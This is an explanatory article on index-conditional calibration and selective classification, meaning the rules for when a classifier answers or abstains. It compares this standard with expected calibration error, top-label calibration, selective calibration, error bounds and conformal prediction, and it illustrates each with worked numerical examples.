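# Index-conditional calibration and the 0.95 target: what they guarantee when test data shift

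## What is a selective classifier, and what is a calibration split for?

Index-conditional calibration is a standard of reliability for machine-learning classifiers that may decline to answer. Allen Schmaltz introduced it in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025). Schmaltz works at Reexpress AI, which develops the method built around the standard. At least a stated share of the answers the classifier gives, usually 95 percent, must be right, and this must hold for each predicted label and for each true label. Developers choose the rule for when to answer using labelled data kept out of training, then apply it to new, unlabelled data. Whether the standard still holds there depends on how closely the new data resemble the old.

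### A classifier that may pass

A selective classifier gives a label only if its score for that label reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. For example, a classifier might label statements such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" true or false, and give each label a score between 0.5 and 1 that estimates the probability that the label is right. The developer picks the threshold, and statements that score below it go to a person. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write a selective classifier as a pair (h, g), where h gives the label and g the score. For an input x and a threshold τ, the output is h(x) if g(x, h) ≥ τ, and a symbol for "no answer" if not.

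The statements that clear the threshold form the accepted set. The acceptance rate is the size of that set divided by the number of all statements, and the accuracy on the accepted set is the share of accepted statements whose label is right. Here are invented figures for 1,000 statements:

| Threshold | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted and right | Accuracy on the accepted set | Left to the person |
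|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 100% | 860 | 86% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 70% | 651 | 93% | 300 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 50% | 480 | 96% | 500 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 20% | 198 | 99% | 800 |

The two columns mean little on their own, because raising the threshold from lowest to highest cuts the number of missed wrong labels from 140 to 2 but increases the share of statements the person has to read from none to four out of five.

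The accuracy is also an average over all statements that score above the threshold, and it is lower for those just above it. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.80 reports 93 percent accuracy, but of the 200 accepted statements that score between 0.80 and 0.90, only 171 (85.5 percent) are right.

The share of inputs a classifier must decline to reach a given accuracy depends on the classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this share on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network was right on 93.5 percent of the images when it had to answer every time. When they asked for at most 5 percent errors, it answered on 96 percent of the test images and was right on 95.1 percent of those. When they asked for at most 1 percent, it answered on 79 percent and was right on 99.1 percent of those.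 The weaker classifier in the table would have to give up roughly half its statements to reach 95 percent accuracy, while this network gave up 4 percent of its images.

It also depends on how well the score ranks the cases. The classifier in the table labels 860 statements correctly, so a perfect score would rank those 860 ahead of the 140 mistakes, and the developer could accept 86 percent of the statements with no errors. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap. At an acceptance rate of 70 percent, the gap in the table is 7 percentage points. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't close the gap, because the same statements still come first. But it does change which statements clear a fixed threshold like 0.95, which matters a good deal for a standard that refers to cases "scored 0.95 or more".

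The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons a classifier may be uncertain. One is ambiguity. "The bank is closed" may be true or false depending on facts the text leaves out, and more training data won't settle it. The other is novelty, where a statement is unlike anything in the training data, such as a claim about contract law given to a classifier trained on geography. A threshold on the classifier's own score suits ambiguity better than novelty, because a model can give a high score to a wrong answer about unfamiliar material. Schmaltz's Similarity-Distance-Magnitude (SDM) estimator is designed to handle both by accepting only cases that resemble training data the model classified correctly.

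The option to abstain is nearly as old as automatic pattern recognition. In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, proposed that a machine for reading printed characters should reject a character when the data are ambiguous (the paper is in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, a collection edited by Agrawala (1977)). The penalties for errors and rejections would determine when to reject. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the field its present name and much of its vocabulary. Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied selective classification to deep neural networks, with a procedure that finds a threshold to match the error rate a user will tolerate.

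### Training, calibration and test data

Finding that threshold requires labelled data from outside the training set. A large model can nearly memorise its training statements. It will then label them correctly and score them highly, so a threshold that looks safe on those statements will be too low for new ones.

Developers therefore fit the model's parameters to training data and set the threshold using a calibration split, a separate set of labelled cases held back from training. If the 1,000 statements in the table are a calibration split, a developer who wants 95 percent accuracy would rule out a threshold of 0.80 and could choose 0.90. The test data are the statements that arrive afterwards, which have no labels in real use. In an experiment, the researcher has the labels but uses them only after the threshold is final, to count how many accepted answers were right.

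The last count is necessary because the developer chose the threshold for its good results on the calibration split, and those results may be partly luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv randomly split 10,000 held-out images into two halves, set thresholds on one and checked them on the other. For five of their six targets, the error rate was higher on the second half, as expected. The differences were small (4.5 against 4.9 percent at the 5 percent target), which is also expected when about 5,000 images are used to choose a single number. The six accepted sets overlap heavily, so the six results are not independent evidence.

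*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) describes a procedure in which the developer trains the model several times, reshuffling the training and calibration data before each run, and keeps the version with the lowest loss on its calibration split. The split then helps to choose the model as well as the threshold, which makes an untouched test set more important.

The names for these sets vary between papers. Geifman and El-Yaniv call their calibration data a "training set" because their procedure learns the threshold from it. *SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022), a method that gives each class of a medical classifier its own error limit, uses a "validation set" for the same purpose.

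### What "the same distribution" means

A threshold carries over from the calibration split to the test data if the two are alike in the relevant respects. The usual assumption is that every item in both sets, a statement with its label, is drawn independently from the same fixed process. Such items are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

Many of the guarantees for calibration splits require only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition than independent and identically distributed data. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines it as the condition that permuting the calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For example, statements drawn from a box without replacement are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, even though they are not independent, since each draw changes what remains. *Uncertainty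 quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) points out that exchangeable cases are still identically distributed.

If 99 calibration statements and one new statement are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new statement is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ranked by score. It therefore has exactly a 5 percent chance of being among the lowest five. This holds for any classifier, provided the scoring function was final before the calibration data were used. The argument in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) relies on the same condition, because it treats the training data as given, and only then are the calibration scores and the new score exchangeable.

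Exchangeability is easy to break. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists violations such as collections of items picked for their difficulty and test questions that an adversary writes after seeing the calibration data. Schmaltz describes violations as common in practice and hard to foresee, which is much of the motivation for the SDM estimator.

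### Three ways for data to change

Researchers classify such shifts by which part of the data changes, and the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an everyday example of each type.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct label for any given input the same. For example, a program learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and then its users give it cartoons.

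In label shift, the labels become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. The standard example is a disease that spreads to far more patients while its symptoms stay the same.

Concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a system that learned the right word in one region will be wrong in another.

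All three kinds of shift can affect the classifier of statements. Its inputs may change from encyclopaedia sentences to social media posts (covariate shift), or false statements may be three times as common as usual one week (label shift). The same sentence may also change from true to false, as "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" did between 2019 and 2021 (concept shift).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives strict definitions of three kinds of shift. With X for the input and Y for the label, covariate shift changes P(X) but keeps P(Y|X), label shift changes P(Y) but keeps P(X|Y), and concept shift changes P(Y|X) but keeps P(X). Usage is sometimes looser. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the same definition of label shift but illustrates it with the arrival of an entirely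 new class, which is a different and harder problem. Real changes are often mixtures of these shifts.

Holding out a calibration split at random does not protect against any of this. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and many other differences unrelated to the disease. If the company had set aside some of those samples as a calibration split, the split would have contained the same two groups, and the classifier's accuracy on it would have been excellent. But the split would have represented only the samples the company had collected, which included no healthy older men.

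### "Coverage" and "α"

Two pieces of notation cause real confusion in this literature, because they change meaning from one paper to the next.

In work on selective classification, from El-Yaniv and Wiener onwards, "coverage" is the share of cases that the classifier accepts. In conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of candidate labels instead of a single label, coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. A conformal method that returned both "true" and "false" for every statement would have 100 percent coverage without settling whether any statement was true. A selective classifier that accepted no statements would be equally unhelpful, but its coverage would be zero.

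The letter α is worse:

| Where | What α stands for |
|---|---|
| Schmaltz, *Activations* | the minimum accuracy of the accepted set, 0.95 in the experiments |
| Schmaltz, *Universal Verification* | one minus that minimum, so 0.05; the minimum itself is α′ |
| *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* | the error rate the user will tolerate, so 0.05 for 95 percent coverage |
| Rabanser and Papernot | with a hat, the accuracy measured on the accepted set |
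| Lin and colleagues | with a class index, how often the output set misses the true label of that class |
| El-Yaniv and Wiener | a dial from 0 (never err) to 1 (always answer) |

From here on, α is the target, the minimum accuracy that a developer demands of the accepted set. It is 0.95 unless the text gives another value. Conformal papers write their guarantees as 1−α, so a conformal "α = 0.05" corresponds to 0.95 here, though the guarantee is for coverage, not accuracy. "Coverage" is used only in its conformal sense. The acceptance rate is the share of cases that get an answer, and the accepted set is the cases that Schmaltz calls "admitted".

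## What does index-conditional calibration require?

Index-conditional calibration has two parts, one for predicted labels and one for true labels. In *Universal Verification*, Schmaltz builds them from two stricter definitions that are hard to check.

### The definition

The model predicts a label ŷ for an input x, and the estimator E gives that label a score E(x). The notation separates the two because developers can use different estimators with the same model. The correct label is y, and C is the number of possible labels.

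Definition 4.1 is prediction-conditional calibration. For every α from 0 to 1:

P(y = ŷ | ŷ, E(x) = α) = α

Index-conditional calibration requires that 80% of the statements the classifier labels "true" with a score of exactly 0.8 are true. The equivalent must hold for the label "false" and for every other score.

Definition 4.2, class-conditional calibration, sorts the cases by their correct label instead:

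P(y = ŷ | y, E(x) = α) = α

The group is now all the statements that really are true and have a score of 0.8, whichever label the classifier gave them. The classifier must have labelled 80 percent of them "true".

Schmaltz calls both definitions under-specified. Scores are real numbers, so two cases rarely have exactly the same score, and checking either equality requires pooling nearby scores into bins, which the definitions don't specify. Class-conditional calibration also requires sorting cases by their correct labels, which are unknown for new data. Schmaltz still considers class-conditional calibration more informative in general.

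The two equalities also conflict when some labels are more common than others. Suppose 900 false statements and 100 true ones have a score of 0.9, and the classifier labels 90 percent of each kind correctly, which is perfect class-conditional calibration. The classifier then labels 90 true statements and 90 false ones "true", so that label is right half the time. With two labels, both equalities can hold at a score below 1 only if the labels are equally common among the cases with that score.

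Definition 4.3 replaces the equalities with minimums, and the exact score with every score from α up. An estimator is index-conditional calibrated at a target α, which must be greater than 1/C and at most 1, if for every label

P(y = ŷ | ŷ, E(x) ≥ α) ≥ α and P(y = ŷ | y, E(x) ≥ α) ≥ α

The evaluator doesn't have to choose bins because there is only one, from α to 1. For C classes, the check consists of 2C accuracies, or four for a classifier of true and false statements and 20 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

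An estimator that satisfied both equalities exactly would be index-conditional calibrated at every target. Its accuracy on any of these groups would equal the group's average score, which is at least α if every score in the group is at least α. The reverse doesn't hold, because an estimator can meet the minimums while its individual scores are badly off.

α does two jobs in the definition, as the score a case needs for acceptance and as the accuracy the accepted cases must reach. A developer whose classifier reaches 95 percent accuracy at a threshold of 0.90 hasn't yet shown anything about the cases that score 0.95 or more. The difference is partly cosmetic, because the developer could rescale the scores so that 0.90 becomes 0.95.

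*Activations*, the later paper, states the same two conditions as a standard for comparing selective classifiers on labelled test data. Schmaltz calls prediction-conditional accuracy Quantity I and class-conditional accuracy Quantity II. The only change is that the target must exceed 1/2 instead of 1/C. With ten labels, the earlier limit would allow a target of 0.2, which several labels could reach for the same case. Only one label can score above 1/2 if the scores sum to 1.

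### A worked example

Suppose a classifier accepts 1,000 cases at a target of 0.95. It correctly labels 890 of the 900 that belong to class 0 and 96 of the 100 that belong to class 1.

| | Labelled class 0 | Labelled class 1 | Total | Class-conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really class 0 | 890 | 10 | 900 | 0.989 |
| Really class 1 | 4 | 96 | 100 | 0.960 |
| Total | 894 | 106 | 1,000 | |
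| Prediction-conditional accuracy | 0.996 | 0.906 | | |

The overall accuracy is 0.986, and both class-conditional accuracies are above 0.95. But only 96 of the classifier's 106 class 1 predictions were right, an accuracy of 0.906, so it fails the 0.95 target for index-conditional calibration. The ten mistakes on class 0 are about 1% of the 900 class 0 cases but about 9% of the class 1 predictions.

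To pass, the classifier would have to cut those ten mistakes to five. Its predictions of class 1 would then be right 96 times in 101, or just over 0.95.

This makes the standard much stricter than "95 percent accuracy" suggests when one class is rare. Suppose the rarer of two classes has n accepted cases. For class-conditional accuracy to hold, at most (1−α)n of them can get the wrong label. If that many do, prediction-conditional accuracy holds for the rarer label only if the classifier gives that label to at most (1−α)n cases of the other class. Overall accuracy must therefore be at least 1 − 2(1−α)r, where r is the rarer class's share of the accepted set. At a target of 0.95, this minimum is 0.95 when the classes are equally common, 0.99 when the rarer class makes up one case in ten, and 0.999 when it makes up one in a hundred. The example's overall accuracy is 0.986, below the 0.99 it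 needs.

A classifier can also be accurate for each predicted class but not for each true class. Suppose it mislabels 2 of the 900 accepted class 0 cases and 20 of the 100 accepted class 1 cases. Its predictions of each class are then right about 98 percent of the time, as are its predictions overall, but it correctly labels only 80 percent of the accepted class 1 cases.

Which failure is worse depends on who uses the answers. A person who reads the label "class 1" doesn't know the correct label, so they need to know how often that prediction is right. If class 1 means that a patient is ill, patients have more reason to care about class-conditional accuracy, which falls when the classifier labels ill people healthy. Index-conditional calibration requires both because a high value of one doesn't imply a high value of the other.

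### What the definition leaves open

Each of the 2C accuracies is an average over a group. Half of the accepted statements could be about geography and half about contract law, with the classifier right on 99.9 percent of the geography statements and 91 percent of the contract law statements. If accuracy within each topic were about the same for both labels, the classifier would meet the 95 percent target with an accuracy of about 95.5 percent, but someone who asked only about contracts would see an error rate of 9 percent.

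Making scores more accurate on average wouldn't necessarily solve this. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that even a perfectly calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can give individual cases scores far from their true probabilities. They call the resulting error the grouping loss, because it comes from cases that share a score but differ in their true probability of each label. They found it in modern image and text networks, notably under distribution shift.

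The definition also sets no condition on rejected cases, so class-conditional accuracy can be mistaken for the share of all cases in a class that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose 1,000 cases of class 1 arrive, and the classifier rejects 900 of them and labels 96 of the remaining 100 correctly. Its class-conditional accuracy is 0.96, but it labeled only 9.6 percent of all the class 1 cases correctly.

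Index-conditional calibration also does not require a minimum acceptance rate. Schmaltz notes that an estimator that rejects every case meets the definition, and that of two estimators that meet it, the one that rejects fewer cases is better, other things being equal. This preference is not part of the definition, so a report that a classifier "meets the 0.95 target" means little without the acceptance rate.

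The approach does not give a reliable probability for every case. Schmaltz considers this a reasonable tradeoff for language models, because their outputs are often complex and a user can rarely do much with one that is "60 percent acceptable". If the system cannot verify an output, another step is needed, such as splitting the task into simpler ones, searching for more information or asking a person.

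The P in the formulas is a probability under some distribution of cases, so a classifier can pass on one distribution and fail on another. The classifier in the worked example fails with 900 cases of one class and 100 of the other. If the classes were equally common and its class-conditional accuracies stayed the same, both prediction-conditional accuracies would be above 0.96 and it would pass. Schmaltz acknowledges in *Activations* that no method can stay calibrated under every possible shift.

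### Expected calibration error

Papers on calibration more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), a single number for the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it to show that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p, it is right with probability p on the cases where its confidence is p. To measure the departure from this, they divide the scores from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. In each bin they subtract the average score, conf, from the accuracy, acc, and drop the sign. They then average these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n cases:

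ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A low ECE doesn't show that a classifier meets a 0.95 target. Suppose 10 percent of its cases have a score of 0.97 but an accuracy of 0.87. The other 90 percent score below 0.95, and their accuracy matches their scores. The ECE is only 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, but the accepted answers all come from the first group, and 13 percent of them are wrong.

Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Here it would be 0.10, which would show that there was a problem but not whether it lay above or below the threshold.

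Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give the general rule behind this example. For any interval of scores, they multiply the gap between average score and accuracy by the share of cases in the interval. The largest such product is the Cutoff Calibration Error, and it is never greater than the true ECE. So if the ECE is δ and the acceptance rate is q, the gap in the accepted set is at most δ/q. With an ECE of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.02 for a classifier that accepts half its cases, 0.10 for one that accepts a tenth, and 0.50 for one that accepts a fiftieth, where the bound is too loose to be of much use.

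Their reason for using intervals also supports Schmaltz's single bin. A doctor needs to know whether a patient's risk is above the 80 percent threshold for treatment, but rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73 percent from one of 74 percent.

Language models show gaps of this kind when they state their own confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 had the lowest ECE, 0.08. Its most frequent rating was 95, which it gave to 42 percent of its answers, and 85 percent of those were right. A user who accepted the answers rated 95 would have missed a 0.95 target by ten percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68 percent of its answers, and 79 percent of those were right.

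A classifier that never accepts anything can also have a low ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways to obtain a model's confidence on 842 questions. After recalibration, the models' stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because it stayed near the base rate of 28 percent. In nine of the ten test conditions it never exceeded 0.50, so at a target of 0.95 the accepted set would have been empty.

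A classifier can also meet the target despite a visible calibration gap. One that scores every case 0.95 and is right 99.9 percent of the time, for every predicted and every correct label, passes easily even though its ECE is 0.049, almost five times that of the classifier that failed. But if it scored some equally reliable cases 0.94, it would reject them, and people would have to check answers that were almost certainly right.

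### Why ECE depends on the bins

All of these figures depend on measuring the ECE accurately, which is difficult because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose 100 cases score 0.92, of which 99 are right, and another 100 score 0.98, of which 91 are right. In a bin from 0.9 to 1.0, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.95 shows a gap of 0.07 in each half. The cases above 0.95 are the accepted set, and their accuracy of 0.91 is below the target.

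Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error in this way but never create it. They also showed that for any choice of bins, there is a distribution with zero binned error and a true error of at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a recalibrated network had a measured calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

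Limited data can also bias measured ECE upward. Finer bins contain fewer cases, and because ECE ignores the sign of each bin's error, chance differences add up instead of cancelling. A rise in measured ECE with more bins can therefore reflect real error, noise or both. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a probe that reads confidence from a model's internal activity had an ECE of 0.034 with 10 bins and 0.050 with 15, while the ECE of the model's stated confidence went from 0.033 to 0.037. The probe looks about as well calibrated as stated confidence with 10 bins, but clearly worse with 15.

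The effect isn't always large enough to matter. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares ECE at 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins for methods that correct the confidence of image-labelling models. For most methods the values changed little, and the ranking stayed the same.

No choice of bins makes an estimate of ECE accurate for every distribution. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that this limit applies to all estimators of squared ECE, however much data they use. If a classifier's scores can take any value in some interval around 0.5, every estimator is off by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution. The large errors arise in distributions where accuracy jumps erratically as the score rises, which Chatterjee and Barber consider unusual in practice. Their own measure uses no bins. It compares each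 case with the next one in order of score, and it comes close to the true squared ECE when accuracy changes smoothly.

Index-conditional calibration avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require an accuracy for each score. An evaluator with labelled test data only has to count right and wrong answers in 2C groups, although some groups may be small.

### Top-label calibration

The usual ECE pools all the predicted labels, so overconfidence on one label can cancel underconfidence on another. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier that diagnoses diseases. It predicts disease 1 for half the patients, with confidence 0.6, and 20 percent of those predictions are correct. It predicts disease 2 for the other half, also with confidence 0.6, and all of those predictions are correct. The average accuracy is 0.6, so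 the ECE is zero, even though the confidence is far too high for disease 1 and far too low for disease 2.

Their remedy, top-label calibration, is to compare only cases with the same score and the same predicted label. If c(X) is the predicted label and h(X) its score, the requirement is

P(Y = c(X) | h(X), c(X)) = h(X)

Measured this way, the error of the disease classifier is 0.4.

A real network trained on CIFAR-10 showed a milder form of the problem. Among images that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, the average score of 0.545 was close to the accuracy, yet the network was right only about 20 percent of the time when it predicted one class and about 90 percent when it predicted another. The discrepancy was smaller for scores above 0.9, which matter more for a 0.95 target and made up nearly 92 percent of the images. There, the gap between average score and accuracy was about 0.01 overall but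 about 0.05 for one predicted class. Across four networks, the top-label calibration error was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

Top-label calibration is the same equality as Schmaltz's Definition 4.1. Schmaltz describes Quantity I as top-label calibration with a single bin from α to 1. Quantity I is looser, however, because it sets only a minimum, so a classifier with perfect top-label calibration satisfies it.

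A classifier can be right as often as its scores indicate and still fail Quantity II badly. Suppose it gives every accepted statement a score of 0.95. It labels 1,000 statements "false", of which 950 are false, and 20 statements "true", of which 19 are true. Each label is right 95 percent of the time, matching the score. But of the 69 accepted statements that are true, the classifier labelled only 19 correctly, a class-conditional accuracy of 28 percent. According to Schmaltz, Quantity II has no direct counterpart among the usual calibration measures, and the closest is conformal coverage calculated separately for each correct label.

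The names in this literature are inconsistent and can mislead. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, complain of a "perplexing variety" of terms. They call the ordinary notion "confidence calibration" and rename Gupta and Ramdas's version "class-wise confidence calibration", which implies confidence calibration but is not implied by it. Kumar and colleagues use "top-label calibration error" for the ordinary, pooled version, so a low value under that name may not mean that each predicted label is well calibrated.

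### Selective calibration error

ECE and top-label calibration normally include every case, even those that a selective classifier would reject. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, measure calibration on the accepted cases alone. In their two-label version, f(X) is the score for label 1, and a separate selector g(X) equals 1 when the system accepts the case. The system is selectively calibrated if, for every score p that occurs among accepted cases,

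E[Y | f(X) = p, g(X) = 1] = p

Among accepted patients with a predicted cancer risk of 0.7, for example, 70 percent should go on to develop cancer. The selective calibration error measures how far the accepted cases depart from this. It is calculated by raising the gap between score and observed frequency at each score to a power, averaging over the accepted cases, and taking the corresponding root. With a power of 1, it is the ECE of the accepted set before binning.

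Unlike a confidence threshold, the selector is meant to reject cases whose scores are untrustworthy, so it can keep a case with a low but accurate score. Fisch and colleagues also have the user set a minimum acceptance rate, such as 80 percent of cases, and the selector has to reduce the calibration error without going below it. They prove that for any model and any minimum, some selector keeps the calibration error on the accepted cases no higher than the error on all cases.

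| Standard | Which cases it groups together | Accuracy it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration (Guo and colleagues) | Same score | Equal to the score |
| Top-label calibration (Gupta and Ramdas) | Same score and same predicted label | Equal to the score |
| Selective calibration, two labels (Fisch and colleagues) | Accepted, with the same score for label 1 | Frequency of label 1 equal to the score |
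| Index-conditional calibration (Schmaltz) | Accepted, with the same predicted label; and accepted, with the same correct label | At least α |

A classifier that scores every accepted case 0.95 and is right 99.9 percent of the time meets Schmaltz's standard but has a selective calibration error of 0.049. The difference between the two standards matters more for uncertain cases. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30 percent chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" would probably be right, but the risk might change the patient's care. A selectively calibrated system can accept this case and report the 30 percent risk. A classifier with a 0.95 target and accurate scores would have to abstain, and the doctor would learn only that the case was uncertain.

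## What can a calibration split prove about accepted predictions?

A developer can use a calibration split to count how often a classifier was right on past cases. Index-conditional calibration concerns future cases, so the count is only evidence unless a theorem links it to them. Geifman and El-Yaniv bound the error rate of the whole accepted set. Conformal prediction limits how often a set of labels misses the correct one, either over all cases or separately for each true label. These results all assume that new cases come from the same process as the calibration split, an assumption that real data often violate.

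### A bound on the error rate of the accepted set

Geifman and El-Yaniv work with the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted cases:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here f(x) is the predicted label, g(x) is 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it abstains, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The denominator is the acceptance rate. A selective risk of 0.05 means 95 percent accuracy on the accepted set.

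Nobody can compute the selective risk exactly, because it averages over every case that could arrive. But a calibration split gives an upper bound. Suppose a threshold accepts m calibration cases and the classifier gets e of them wrong. If the true error rate were b, the probability of e errors or fewer would be

Σ (m choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to e

This probability falls as b rises. The bound B is the value of b at which the probability falls to δ, a small failure probability the developer picks. The true error rate can exceed B only if the split happened to contain unusually few errors, which has a probability of at most δ.

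A developer who tries several thresholds has several chances to be misled, so the procedure has to pay for each attempt. It sorts the n calibration cases by score and starts with the threshold that accepts the top half. If the bound there is below the error rate the user will tolerate, the next threshold accepts more cases, and if not, fewer. The search takes k = ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, and each step uses δ/k in place of δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem is then

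P(R(f, gᵢ) > Bᵢ for some step i) < δ

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration split. With δ = 0.001, fewer than one split in a thousand would produce a bound that is too low.

For the 1,000 invented statements from the first section, the search has ten steps, so with δ = 0.05 each step gets 0.005. The first threshold accepts the top 500 statements, of which 20, or 4 percent, are wrong. The bound on the error rate is 6.8 percent, so the developer who picked this threshold for its 96 percent accuracy hasn't shown that new statements will reach 95 percent. The top 200 statements, with 2 errors, have a bound of 4.6 percent, which is low enough to prove the target, but accepting only those leaves 300 more statements to the person.

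Larger calibration splits bring the bound closer to the calibration error. With about 5,000 images and δ = 0.001, Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound for their CIFAR-10 network at the 5 percent limit was 4.91 percent, less than half a percentage point above the calibration error. The test error stayed under the bound at all six limits. On ImageNet, they guaranteed with 99.9 percent probability that the correct label would be among the network's top five guesses for at least 98 percent of accepted images, and the network accepted almost 60 percent of images.

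The theorem holds for any score, including a useless one. But with a bad score, the search can end at a bound far from the error rate the user requested, so the developer has to check the resulting bound as well as the requested rate.

The main weakness here is that this is one error rate for the whole accepted set, and overall accuracy of 95 percent does not imply either half of index-conditional calibration. The same binomial argument extends to both halves. For a threshold fixed in advance, the number of errors among accepted calibration cases with a given true label, or with a given predicted label, also follows a binomial distribution. A developer could list k thresholds before looking at the split, compute all 2C bounds at each one with δ/(2Ck) in place of δ, and choose any threshold where every bound is at most 0.05. If the developer then rescaled the scores so that the chosen threshold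 became 0.95, the classifier would, with probability at least 1 − δ, meet the standard on new data from the same distribution. Schmaltz instead starts from conformal prediction.

### Split conformal prediction

In the split version of conformal prediction, the developer trains the model first and then chooses a function V(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits input x. One minus the model's score for y will do. Each of the n calibration cases supplies one value, Vᵢ = V(xᵢ, yᵢ), calculated with its correct label. The developer sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one in place ⌈α(n + 1)⌉, rounding up. This is the quantile step, and the result is q̂. The set for a new input contains every label that fits at least that well:

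C(x) = {y : V(x, y) ≤ q̂}

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ α

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 0.95, q̂ is the 95th smallest value. The set misses the correct label only if the new case's value is among the five largest of the 100. This has the 5 percent chance given in the first section. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new case. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. By convention, q̂ is then infinite, so every set contains every label.

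The probability here is taken over both the calibration split and the new case. Sets from one split might contain the correct label 93 percent of the time and sets from another 97 percent, and the theorem bounds only the average across splits. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, by contrast, holds for nearly every split.

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it averages over all new cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far each patient's blood pressure will drop. The ranges could be right for 95 percent of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

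### From sets to single answers

A selective classifier has to give one label, so the natural rule is to answer when the conformal set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this rule for two labels. It treats a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection.

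Single-label predictions can be less than 95 percent accurate even when coverage is 0.95. Suppose that out of 1,000 statements, 600 get both labels and 400 get one label, and 50 of those 400 are wrong. The 600 sets with both labels always contain the correct one, as do 350 of the single-label sets, so coverage is 950 in 1,000, or 0.95. Accuracy on the single-label predictions is 350 in 400, or 0.875.

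The general relation follows from the same bookkeeping. A set with both labels never misses and an empty set always does, so if ε is the overall miss rate,

error rate of one-label sets = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

With no empty sets and a miss rate of 5 percent, the error rate among answers is 12.5 percent if the classifier answers 40 percent of cases, 25 percent if it answers 20 percent, and 100 percent if it answers 5 percent. Empty sets lower this error rate because they count as misses but not as answers. At the same miss rate, if 3 percent of sets are empty and the other 97 percent contain one label, about 2 percent of the answers are wrong.

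Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several conflicting formulas for this error rate. The formula closest to correct is exact when the method is given the true label after each prediction and updates on it. For a fixed calibration split, it is approximately right only if the split is large. The exact statement for a fixed split needs two parameters, an error level and a probability over the draw of the split, much like Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

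The gap can be wide in practice. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the sets were supposed to miss the true label at most 1 percent of the time. Among the compounds whose set contained only the label "active", the ones a chemist would want to pursue, more than 30 percent were not active. The 1 percent guarantee can still hold if such sets make up no more than about 3 percent of the total.

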